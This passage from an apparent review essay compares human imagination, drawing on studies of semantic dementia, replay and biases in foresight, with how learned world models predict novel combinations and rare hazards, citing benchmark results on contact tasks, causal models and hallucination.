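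General knowledge may matter for everyone else too. The best evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean but remember recent events fairly well. Early Alzheimer's disease has roughly the opposite effect. *Considering the role of semantic memory in episodic future thinking* (Irish, Addis and colleagues, 2012) compared 11 people with semantic dementia, 11 with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy people. Each had to describe three specific events from the past year and three new ones that might happen in the next year.

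The Alzheimer's patients did poorly on both tasks. The patients with semantic dementia recalled recent events relatively well but were severely impaired when describing future ones, which suggests that imagining the future requires more than remembered details.

*The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* (Irish and Piguet, 2013) reports that 80% of the future events these patients described were past events retold in full, although the instructions had asked for something new. The figure rests on about 33 descriptions, three from each of 11 patients, but it is a striking example of the recasting that Addis and colleagues had designed their experiment to prevent. These patients could retrieve an old event but could rarely break it up and build a different one.

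Irish and colleagues favour the explanation that general knowledge works as a scaffold. Pendleton and Clayton illustrate this with a birthday party. To imagine one, a person starts with the general idea of a birthday party, with guests, cake and presents, and then adds details such as a friend's face or the taste of a certain cake. Without the general idea, the person has plenty of details but can't tell which belong together. Consistent with this, when the patients tried to imagine future events, they included many details from unrelated episodes. Remembering a past event avoids this problem because its details already fit together.

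Hippocampal damage could instead explain the patients' difficulty imagining future events, since the hippocampus shrinks at least as much in semantic dementia as in Alzheimer's disease at a similar stage. However, their fairly good memory for recent events makes it less likely that hippocampal damage alone was responsible. Their difficulty also correlated with tissue loss in the left inferior temporal gyrus and the temporal poles, regions associated with general knowledge, though a correlation in such a small group is modest evidence. Other patients with semantic dementia have also shown impaired future thinking, and *Episodic Future Thinking in Semantic Dementia*, a later imaging study, describes the behavioural results as consistent.

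Irish and Piguet leave open how the loss of knowledge impairs the imagining of new events. Patients may lack the outline that a new event needs. Or joining details may itself require first finding a meaningful connection between them, so losing that knowledge would also disrupt the joining. The patients' own judgements give little sign of the problem. *Mental time travel* (2013), a summary from NeuRA, the Australian research institute where Irish and Piguet worked, reports that patients rated their imagined future events as just as detailed as their memories, although the imagined events were less detailed.

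The wet hill example shows why people need abstract knowledge to imagine new events. A driver who remembers a steep hill and a wet road can picture the steep hill wet without knowing what the car will do on it. To predict the slide, the driver has to know that water reduces grip, and this knowledge has to apply beyond the roads where the driver learned it. On the wet ramp, a learned world model likewise needed to have learned friction and slope as separate causes.

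People may be able to think ahead in some ways without imagining a scene. The patient D.B. could not recall his personal past or imagine himself in his own future, but Irish and Piguet note that he could still think ahead about public events. Marchetti (2014) reports in *Attention and working memory* that K.C., whose mind went blank when he thought about tomorrow, could weigh future rewards about as well as healthy people. Healthy people usually picture the future when they make such choices, so K.C. apparently reached similar decisions in a different way. Someone with amnesia might likewise know that a wet hill is dangerous without being able to picture an accident there.

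### Sequences the brain has never lived through

Recordings from rats show recombination at a much finer scale. The rat hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a corridor, its place cells fire one after another. When it later pauses or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in a rapid burst, tracing the route forwards or backwards, which neuroscientists call replay.

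Replay can also follow routes other than those the animal has just taken. Pendleton and Clayton describe sequences that occur immediately before a rat sets off and trace a possible path from its current position to a remembered goal. In 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues reported sequences that followed a shortcut the rats had never taken. The rats knew the individual places, so these sequences were again novel combinations, but nobody had prompted the rats to produce them, which makes them closer to spontaneous proposals than anything in the shuffled-memory experiments. The recordings cannot show whether a rat experiences anything like imagination during replay.

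In 2023, Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues looked for a similar process in people. Participants solved puzzles in which they had to work out how a set of elements fitted together. The team used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's faint magnetic fields and can follow events lasting only a few hundredths of a second. They found rapid sequences of brain activity that joined elements into possible arrangements, as if the brain were trying out one hypothesis after another. Early sequences involved the more predictable parts of the puzzle and later ones the uncertain parts, and over time the sequences converged on the correct arrangement.

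This is more than free recombination, because the brain also appeared to narrow down the options. It could do so because the puzzles gave participants a target to check each arrangement against. A driver imagining a slide on a wet hill has no such target and can judge it only by memory and general knowledge, either of which may be wrong.

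## Where does human imagination fail, and would a machine share its limits?

A driver who can picture a car sliding down a wet hill may still think it too unlikely to worry about, and many hazards never come to mind. Psychologists have documented several such failures of foresight. If these failures happen because people build imagined events from past experience, a world model that learns from recorded experience might fail in similar ways.

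### When ease of imagining stands in for likelihood

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening. They compared this to running a simulation model from some starting conditions and noting which outcomes it readily produces. A planner does something similar when it runs rollouts in a world model.

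In a study of what people imagine easily, students read a story about a Mr. Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car at an intersection. They then completed his family's thought, "If only...". In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his regular route but left work unusually early. In the first version 33 answers changed the route, compared with 8 in the second. Nobody in either group wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier.

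To imagine the accident not happening, the students mostly changed something unusual back to normal. That makes sense for explaining an accident afterwards, but anticipating one means starting from a normal day and adding something unusual, which people do less readily. Kahneman and Tversky therefore hypothesized, but did not measure, that people overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that have one plausible story behind them and underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways.

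*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how people estimated the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. They judged that accidents kill about as many people as diseases do, but diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. People generally overestimated dramatic causes, which are easy to recall and picture, and underestimated less dramatic ones.

People show the same preference for one smooth story when they plan. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5, not counting four who still had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went as poorly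 as it possibly could.

Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), so the forecasts still contained information. In later experiments, people who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go. The bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new forecast. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that each step of a plan looks safe on its own. If a plan has 50 independent steps and each goes right 98% of the time, at least one will go wrong in 64% of attempts.

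People find it even harder to allow for a problem that nobody has mentioned. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures each one caused. For one group, the diagram left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8% to cover the missing branches, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

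### When experience sets the ceiling

The geographer Robert Kates found a more persistent failure when he interviewed home and business owners on the flood plain of LaFollette, Tennessee, a town that had flooded badly in 1950. In his 1962 study, which Slovic and colleagues quote, he blamed much of the difficulty of improving flood control on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". People seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those in recent floods. Fewer than a quarter of the residents could name an emergency measure they would take.

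Even after a real flood, some business owners let their precautions lapse. They stocked up on sandbags, then gradually got rid of the sand, and by the time they were interviewed they were no longer sure where the bags were. William Travis's *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates* retells this story and adds that Kates criticized the experts nearly as harshly. One engineering estimate of the flood expected once in 1,000 years on the local creek was about one and a half times another source's estimate of the largest probable flood.

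Young children often deny that unusual events can happen. Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey reported in 2007 that four-year-olds call improbable things, such as owning a pet crocodile, impossible nearly as often as they do walking through a wall. Goulding and Friedman, in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, tested 120 children aged four to six and found that they more readily accepted that an improbable event could happen if it resembled one they had just heard about.

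Adults usually accept that improbable events are possible, so this limit mostly affects children, and even their difficulty may be superficial. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, Stahl and Feigenson (2024) compared how 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after watching nearly identical improbable and impossible events, and concluded that the children did tell them apart. Perhaps young children notice the difference before they can use it to answer questions about what could happen.

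Adults neglect rare events when they learn about them from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds, and the others pressed buttons to sample the outcomes as often as they liked before choosing. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

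The students who sampled typically stopped after about 15 presses, roughly seven for each option. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven presses 48% of the time. Across all six problems, 78% of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. Psychologists still argue about whether small samples explain the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after small samples are accounted for. The sampling problem doesn't depend on human psychology, so it applies equally to a machine's training log. If an accident happens on one trip in 10,000, a log of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no such accident.

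### From people to machines

One could argue from these cases that learned world models have a built-in limit:

1. Human imagination recombines stored material.
2. Learned world models also build their predictions from their training data.
3. So both are blind to any hazard that cannot be composed from what they have stored.

The experiments with shuffled memories only partly support the first premise. They show that people can recombine old details, but because the researchers supplied those details, they don't show that recombination is all people do. The results from semantic dementia suggest that imagination also needs general knowledge, which includes rules as well as details.

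The failures described above are also poor evidence for the argument's conclusion, since most of them were not failures to combine known things. Buehler's students knew about their earlier late assignments, and any mechanic knows that ignitions fail. Anyone can picture Mr. Jones arriving three seconds earlier. In each case people had the material but either did not think of it or gave it too little weight. Even in LaFollette, the residents could presumably have understood a sentence about water a metre higher than in 1950. People often fail to foresee events they were able to imagine, and a machine that searched more thoroughly could avoid many of these errors while still having the limit described in the argument's conclusion.

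The second premise is true if "build from" means "learn from", but the conclusion follows only if it has the narrower meaning that a prediction is an arrangement of stored pieces. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its predictions fit the data, and the result may be a rule that also holds outside the data. The limit also depends on more than the data, since the model that drew two shapes separately had trained on the same pictures as the network that failed.

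Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on which parts a model has and its rules for joining them, as the wet ramp showed. The defensible version of the argument is that a world model will miss hazards its learned parts and rules cannot express. Experiments are needed to find out whether those rules are good enough for a particular hazard.

### A neural network that remembers and imagines

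The analogy would be stronger if human imagination itself worked like a trained neural network. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) presents a computer model of memory based on this idea. The model has two networks, one of which represents the hippocampus and stores each image after a single exposure. Given random noise, this network returns stored images, which models replay during rest. Spens and Burgess used 10,000 of these replayed images to train the other network, a variational autoencoder that represents slower learning in the rest of the brain.

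Its encoder compresses each image $x$ into 20 latent variables $z$, and its decoder turns them back into an image $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lvert x - \hat{x} \rvert + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the average reconstruction error. The second penalises the encoder when the distribution of its latent variables differs from a standard bell curve. Because of this penalty, a random draw from the bell curve will usually decode into a realistic image that was never in the training data.

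This gives the model several ways to imagine. It can decode latent variables drawn at random or from a chosen category. It can take points on the line between two remembered scenes to produce a series of intermediate ones. It can also do arithmetic on scenes by computing $z_A + (z_B - z_C)$. If scene B differs from scene C only in having a sphere in place of a cylinder, the result is scene A with the same replacement.

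The same network also distorts what it recalls. After Spens and Burgess trained a version on handwritten digits, its reconstructions of each digit resembled one another more than the originals did. When they showed a network scenes viewed from unusually near or far away, it reconstructed them from a more typical distance. People make similar errors when they remember photographs, though researchers debate under which conditions. If a world model has this tendency, it will make the unusual scenes that matter most for safety look more ordinary.

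An extended version of the model partly remedies this. When the generative network predicts part of an observed scene badly, such as an unfamiliar animal in a forest, the hippocampal network stores that detail separately and restores it during recall. This preserves surprising details in memory, but it can't help the model predict surprising events that haven't happened yet, because there is no observation to compare the prediction with.

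This is the closest link between the two kinds of imagination, since world models also have latent states and often decoders. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent even used a variational autoencoder to compress what it saw. But the evidence is limited. The simulations show that such a network can reproduce several known features of human memory, but not that the brain learns this way, and Spens and Burgess describe their choice of network as illustrative. Their simulations also use only still images and lists of words, and don't model how one event leads to another. The network can imagine a red sphere in a room where it has only seen a red cube, but it doesn't predict whether the sphere will roll away.

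Later work partly fills this gap with text. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, a generative network learned from 500 short stories that a model of the hippocampus had stored in compressed form. With training, the network's versions of the stories moved closer to the stored ones but kept some distortions. Stories at least have an order of events, but reproducing them doesn't test whether a network can predict the result of a physical action.

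*The hippocampus as a generative model* discusses an older system that learns from its own imagination, the Helmholtz machine, which was a forerunner of the variational autoencoder. In its "sleep" phase, the machine generates examples and uses them to train the part that interprets incoming data. That part therefore learns to interpret the kind of data the model produces, which may differ from real data. A policy trained inside a world model's rollouts faces a similar problem.

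### Where the comparison breaks down

Machines can learn from far more experience than one person has, but not all of them do. At 16 waking hours a day, RoboJEPA's robot video amounts to less than three years of experience, and the recorded play used to train Dreamer 4 to about five months. A million hours of web video would be 171 years. Breadth may matter even more than quantity. Kates's residents mostly knew one creek, while a large video collection can show floods on many rivers.

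Broad data can still be unrepresentative. In discussing why people misjudge causes of death, Slovic and colleagues cite a comparison of two American newspapers. Both ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. People also choose what to film and share, so a model trained on their videos may learn a similarly skewed picture of how often things go wrong.

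A computer can also imagine many more futures than a person can. RoboJEPA's planner makes hundreds of thousands of single-step predictions in roughly the time a person takes to imagine one new event. If a world model correctly gives a glass a 5% chance of tipping over, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of 100 sampled rollouts will show it tipping. Hertwig's students stopped sampling long before they reached 100. But extra rollouts draw only on what the model has already learned, so they can't replace new observations of the world. If the model has learned that glasses never tip, no rollout will show one tipping, even if it runs a million.

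People have the advantage in other respects. Someone who has slipped on ice knows what losing grip feels like and that falling hurts. A model trained on video alone gets no direct signal of force, weight or pain. It has to infer friction from how things move, and it has no built-in reason to treat a fall as worse than any other motion. Designers can supply some of this with force sensors and penalties, if they think to include them.

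People can also use theory, language and instruments to get beyond their own memories, which the argument from recombination tends to leave out. They can calculate the height of a 1,000-year flood from rainfall and the shape of a valley without living through one, though the answers can vary as much as they did in LaFollette. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Few doctors have ever seen a case, but a parent can learn of the risk by reading one sentence. In their experiment, students who read the odds took the rare loss far more seriously than those who had to discover it.

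Learning about hazards from description can also lead to errors. According to Slovic and colleagues, people can come to see a hazard as riskier just because others discuss it, regardless of the evidence. But a warning can also tell people about a hazard they have never experienced. A world model trained only on video cannot learn about hazards this way, though one also trained on text might.

### Three predictions for world models

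The comparison is too loose to establish what machines can foresee, but it suggests what to look for in experiments.

Recombination should work best when the parts do not interact. In the images that Spens and Burgess used, the colour of a wall has no effect on the object in front of it, so a network can change one without changing the other. But whether a robot slides depends on slope and wetness together. A world model should therefore predict what happens more accurately for a familiar object in a new room than for a familiar slope with a new surface, even if neither combination appears in its training data.

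Where data are missing, a world model will probably fill the gap with something like the nearest familiar case, so its errors will tend to make new situations look too much like old ones. The residents Kates studied expected floods like the ones they remembered, and the autoencoder pulled odd views towards typical ones. Similarly, a robot that has driven only on gentle ramps would probably predict that a steep ramp will behave much like the steepest it has driven on. That prediction would look reasonable on video, which makes it more dangerous than an obviously garbled one.

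Finally, abstract or verbal knowledge should help a world model predict hazards its recordings lack. A test could compare two models trained on the same recordings, one of which also learns from text or has physical laws built in. It should measure whether the added knowledge leads to more accurate predictions and safer actions, because a system could generate text explaining that wet ramps are slippery and still produce a rollout in which the robot drives down one safely.

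## Can world models predict correctly when familiar parts are combined in new ways?

World models can predict some novel combinations correctly, especially when the parts do not affect each other. They are much less reliable when one object pushes, grips or blocks another. Researchers found this by recombining familiar factors while keeping each one within its range in the training data.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators on computer-drawn shapes that moved exactly according to the laws of mechanics, so they could measure how far each prediction was from the correct motion. For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. Even a perfect video would have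 had an error of 0.010, because the measuring tool was slightly imprecise. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced it.

In one test of new combinations, each video showed four objects, chosen from eight, falling and colliding. Models trained on 60 of the 70 possible sets of four and were tested on the other 10. As the training data grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of test predictions that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. The test was fairly forgiving, though, because a collision usually involves only two objects at a time, and every pair of objects appeared together in training. Each pair is in 15 of the 70 sets, so holding out 10 sets could not exclude any pair.

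The models often seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying a rule. For example, a model trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares might, when shown a red square, turn it into a ball right after the opening frames. Red things and squares were both familiar, but the model gave more weight to colour than to shape. This error is easy to miss because the rest of the video can look normal. Zidan and colleagues conclude that video generators in 2026 still reproduce common physical regularities without enforcing physical laws.

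### New goals built from familiar parts

Kang's generators continued a video from its first frames and received no actions, whereas a planner needs predictions of what each possible action would do. Nam and colleagues test such predictions directly in the AnyGoal benchmark. They trained models on expert recordings of four simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, an agent moves through a gap between two rooms. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. In Insert-Peg, a jointed arm fits a peg into a slot, and in Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it.

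The team then gave the same models eight new goals without retraining them. Four of these involve moving through free space:

- TR-Route: follow a triangular route in TwoRoom.
- Avoid-T: go to a corner without touching the block.
- Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg.
- Cube-Hop: move the gripper between points and leave the cube alone.

The other four require contact with an object:

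- Stack-T: place the block over the target but facing the opposite way.
- Push-T Anti-goal: push the block away from the target.
- Extract-Peg: pull the peg out of the box.
- Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

Every factor in every new task, such as the block's angle or the agent's position, passed three checks that it stayed familiar. The checks compared its values with the range seen in training, measured their distance from the training average relative to the normal spread, and looked for values in sparsely covered regions. The tasks were designed so that the full combinations of factors and actions could still be rare in the training data. Cube-Diagonal is a borderline case because Nam and colleagues describe gripping by the edges as a new kind of contact.

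Five of the models worked from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict latent states, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate pictures. The other three received the simulator's true state, including exact positions and angles, so their errors could not come from misinterpreting images. All eight used the same cross-entropy method planner, which carried out a full 25-step plan before taking a new observation. This gives fewer chances to correct errors than in RoboJEPA, which replans after two actions.

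### Moving freely and making contact

LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T, and DINO-WM's fell from 74% to 11%, although Avoid-T sounds easier because the agent only has to move around the block. The predictors that received the true state succeeded at least 99% of the time, so the recordings contained enough information to learn how the agent moves. The image-based models did not make full use of that information.

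The table gives the range of results within each group of models. The last column gives the true-state predictors' one-step prediction error as a multiple of their error on the original task.

| Task | Planning success, true state | Planning success, images | Relative error, true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 99–100% | 76–100% | 1 |
| TR-Route (free) | 100% | 62–100% | 0.01–1.0 |
| **Push-T** | 89–93% | 5–85% | 1 |
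| Avoid-T (free) | 99–100% | 0–85% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 54–71% | 4–46% | 70–476 |
| Push-T Anti-goal (contact) | 76–81% | 5–57% | 13–52 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 71–74% | 2–70% | 1 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 81–92% | 28–74% | 0.1–1.5 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 17–25% | 6–24% | 3.6–54 |
| **Cube** | 21–30% | 11–73% | 1 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 58–95% | 6–89% | 0.1–30 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 11–19% | 7–55% | 0.6–1,026 |

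With the true state, planning success held steady or improved on every free-space goal and fell on every goal that required contact. Prediction error also rose on the contact tasks, often by a factor of ten to a thousand. This supports the idea that recombination works best when the parts do not interact. A step to the left has much the same effect anywhere in an empty room, but the effect of a push depends on where and at what angle the agent touches the block.

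On Push-T Anti-goal, predictors trained only on examples of experts pushing the block towards the target still succeeded about four times in five when they had to push it away. The error ratios also depend on how large the original error was. The predictor with the 476-fold increase on Stack-T started with an error of 0.000005, so its new error was only 0.0024. Another predictor's error seemed to improve on Cube-Diagonal, but its error on the original Cube task was about 900 times that of its closest rival.

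A planner can score well even when its world model predicts badly. On Cube-Hop, one predictor's error grew 14-fold, yet its planning success rose from 30% to 95%. The gripper no longer had to move the cube, and many routes lead to the same point in free space. A planner can therefore reach its goal by a route very different from the one it predicted. That is harmless in an empty simulation but could be dangerous with a person standing nearby.

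### Learning what the expert usually does

A model trained on expert recordings can also predict them well while ignoring the action it receives, as with the recorded driver described earlier. In Push-T, for example, an expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model that has learned this habit may predict that the agent will approach the block even when the planner proposes moving away.

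Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this by holding the state fixed and changing the action. They took a recorded state $s$ with its recorded action $a$, substituted each of nine other familiar actions $a'$ in turn, and measured how much the model's internal representation $\phi$ changed:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{a'} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert_2$$

A score near zero means the model's predictions barely depend on the action. Scores were lower where experts behave most predictably, such as far from the block in Push-T, and this pattern appeared in all four base tasks.

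A low score does not prove that a prediction is wrong. In Push-T, some of the difference could be correct, because an action near the block can move both the agent and the block, while the same action further away moves only the agent. The scores are more convincing alongside the poor results on Avoid-T. Another clue comes from Sensorimotor World Model, which is also trained to infer which action led from one latent state to the next, so it cannot discard the effects of actions as easily. It was the only image-based model to keep its success rate on Avoid-T, at 85%, although it succeeded only 32% of the time on Stack-T.

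The actions that matter most for safety are often the ones that competent operators avoid. Nam and colleagues note that developers can mix recordings from several policies but cannot easily check whether the mixture covers enough combinations. Recording the missing combinations may require causing the accidents the model is meant to prevent.

### Familiar factors in unfamiliar pictures

A new combination of familiar factors can produce an image unlike any in the training data. The encoder may then encode the scene incorrectly before the dynamics model makes a prediction. TwoRoom largely avoids this problem because only the agent's position changes and the test positions are familiar. Even so, DriftWorld's planning success fell from 90% to 73% on TR-Route, while its prediction error dropped to about a hundredth of its original value. Evidently, a planner cannot always compare accurate predictions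 usefully with the goal.

*stable-worldmodel* (May 2026) shows that the image-based models are sensitive to changes in test conditions. When Maes and colleagues tested planning on Push-T with starting points and goals from expert recordings, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time. When they came from recordings of random movements, its success rate fell to 51%, and DINO-WM's fell from 92% to 20%. Changing the background colour as well reduced LeWorldModel's success rate to 6%, although the colour does not affect how the block moves.

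These tests go beyond recombining familiar parts, because the background colour was one not seen in training. Nobody checked that the random recordings kept every other factor within its familiar range. Some changes did little harm. PLDM, another latent model, succeeded 52% of the time with a differently shaped agent and 51% with the original. LeWorldModel performed better with green backgrounds than with most other colours, perhaps because the target in the training images was green. A delivery robot with similar weaknesses might plan badly in a new building just because the floor was a different colour.

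### When correct recombination is guaranteed

In some cases, mathematics can guarantee correct predictions for new combinations. The simplest case is additive, in which the state and the action each make a separate contribution to the next state:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + g(a_t)$$

Once a model has learned $f$ and $g$, it can predict the effect of any familiar action in any familiar state. Movement through free space roughly works this way. Nam and colleagues connect this to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that each mechanism keeps working the same way when the circumstances around it change.

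Knowing that the dynamics are additive is still not enough if the expert always takes the same action $\pi(z)$ in state $z$. One could add any function $h(\pi(z))$ to $f$ and subtract $h(a)$ from $g$ without changing any prediction on the recordings, but the predictions for other actions would change. The recordings must therefore include some states in which the expert took more than one action.

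Contact breaks the additive form, but recombination can still work if each effect depends on only a few things. Proposition 1 in the AnyGoal paper makes this precise. It divides the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within a regime, each factor $k$ has its own mechanism $T_k$, which uses a small set of inputs $u_k$. For a block, these might be its position and the force on it, but not the colour of the wall. The proposition makes four assumptions:

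1. The state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and the dynamics stay the same when the goal changes.
2. Training has found the correct mechanisms for the inputs it covered, and the model can tell which regime it is in.
3. Each mechanism depends on a small, fixed set of inputs.
4. In the new task, the inputs to each mechanism stay within the training support for that regime.

If $\epsilon_k$ is the largest error of mechanism $k$ on the inputs covered in training, the error of a one-step prediction for a new combination is at most

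$$\lVert \hat{T}(z,a) - T(z,a) \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$$

For example, with four factors and a maximum error of 0.01 in each, the total error cannot exceed 0.02, however unusual the combination. Errors can still build up when the model makes several predictions in a row.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because expert recordings alone may not reveal the correct mechanisms. Nam and colleagues present the proposition as an illustration and do not claim that current training methods satisfy it. The fourth assumption is a particular problem for hazards. The delivery robot has never slid, so it has no training data from the sliding regime, and the guarantee does not cover what happens after its wheels lose grip on the wet ramp. Many accidents involve a similar change of regime, such as from standing to falling.

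### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and how strongly. It can therefore predict what happens when someone changes a variable from outside, while correlations alone are not always enough to predict this. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that can cope with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model.

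They measure performance by regret, the difference in expected utility between the best possible policy and the agent's policy. They consider "local interventions", which set a variable to a chosen value or transform its value in a fixed way, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. If its regret never exceeds $\delta$ under any of these changes, then in almost all environments one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. Each probability in that model differs from the true one by at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

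The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a monitoring system has to decide whether to warn that a robot will slide on a certain ramp. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed slide, so a perfect system warns whenever the probability of a slide is above 10%. The robot never slides when the ramp is dry. An experimenter tells the system that the ramp will be wet with probability $p$ and gradually raises $p$. If the warnings begin at $p = 0.2$, the system must be treating the probability of a slide on a wet ramp as $0.1/0.2 = 50\%$. Enough such tests can reveal the whole network of causes that affect the utility.

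The theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model will do badly after at least some of the changes, but it does not guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to find policies with low regret. But the training data may not reveal the causes. For example, if two variables always rise and fall together, recordings of them may not show which one influences the other.

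The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, and no real robot has passed such a test. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment, which is true of a warning that nobody acts on but not of a robot that pushes things. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do change their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The theorem doesn't cover the addition of a new variable, such as the movement of a ferry deck, because that isn't a local intervention.

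### Training for new scenes inside a world model

Some of the best positive evidence comes from real robots. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a robot policy that takes in images and written instructions and had already learned to imitate human demonstrations. They trained it further inside a video world model, then tested it on physical tasks that had not been part of that training.

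To practise a task, the system needs only a starting image and an instruction. The policy makes eight attempts inside the world model, each up to 40 steps long, and a general-purpose AI model, GPT-4o, watches the generated videos and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

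where $r_k$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight have the same result, the system discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

The researchers compared this policy with three others on the real robot. One had only imitated demonstrations, another had also imitated successful attempts generated in the world model, and the third had practised in SIMPLER, a conventional software simulator.

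| Real-robot task | Imitation only | Also imitated generated successes | Practised in SIMPLER | Practised in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the world model gave the best results on three of the four tasks. SIMPLER seemed to have an advantage because its training included digital copies of the test scenes. It also used a different reward, so the difference in results can't be attributed to simulator quality alone.

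In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the system only the first image and the instruction from each real test scene, then let it practise in that scene inside the world model. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100% on the real robot, without any physical practice in that scene, though performance on other tasks generally got worse. The team also added distracting objects to some training images and wrote new instructions for others. Success rose from 74% to 78% with the added objects and to 81% with the new instructions, but the researchers measured this only inside the world model, where a test cannot reveal the model's own mistakes.

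The real-robot results show that a world model can predict unpractised scenes well enough to teach useful behaviour. How novel those scenes were is less clear, because the policy had learned from demonstrations on the same type of robot and the world model had trained on a large collection of robot recordings. Unlike Nam and colleagues, the researchers did not check the coverage of each factor and combination. Sharma and colleagues report that the method stops working when the starting image is too far from the world model's training data. A policy can also learn a good grasp from predictions that are usually right, whereas foreseeing a rare accident may depend on getting one unusual prediction right.

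## What do world models predict where their training data are thin?

When a world model has little training data for a situation, it usually generates video that looks smooth and believable but differs from what would really happen. Researchers call this hallucination, a term they borrowed from work on language models.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. On this view, it concentrates in states and actions that the training data rarely include, so developers can predict where it will occur and prevent it by adding the right data. To test this, they assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, robot manipulation, navigation and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and held back the other 10.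 Each task came with its simulator, so they could collect new data wherever the model did badly. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames, while the 20 with the least supplied only 0.7%.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Perceptual hallucination happens in the encoder and decoder, before the model predicts anything. Hansen and Wang give the example of a maze whose layout is not in the training data. When the model encodes and decodes an image of this maze, the reconstruction can show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training. In effect, the encoder has matched the unfamiliar scene to the nearest one it can represent.

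The dynamics model then starts from the wrong maze, so even if its predictions are perfect, the planner may choose a route through a real wall. Frequent replanning normally removes errors that build up along a rollout, but it may not help here, because the encoder can make the same substitution in every new image. An encoder with this fault might represent an unfamiliar hole in the floor as intact floor.

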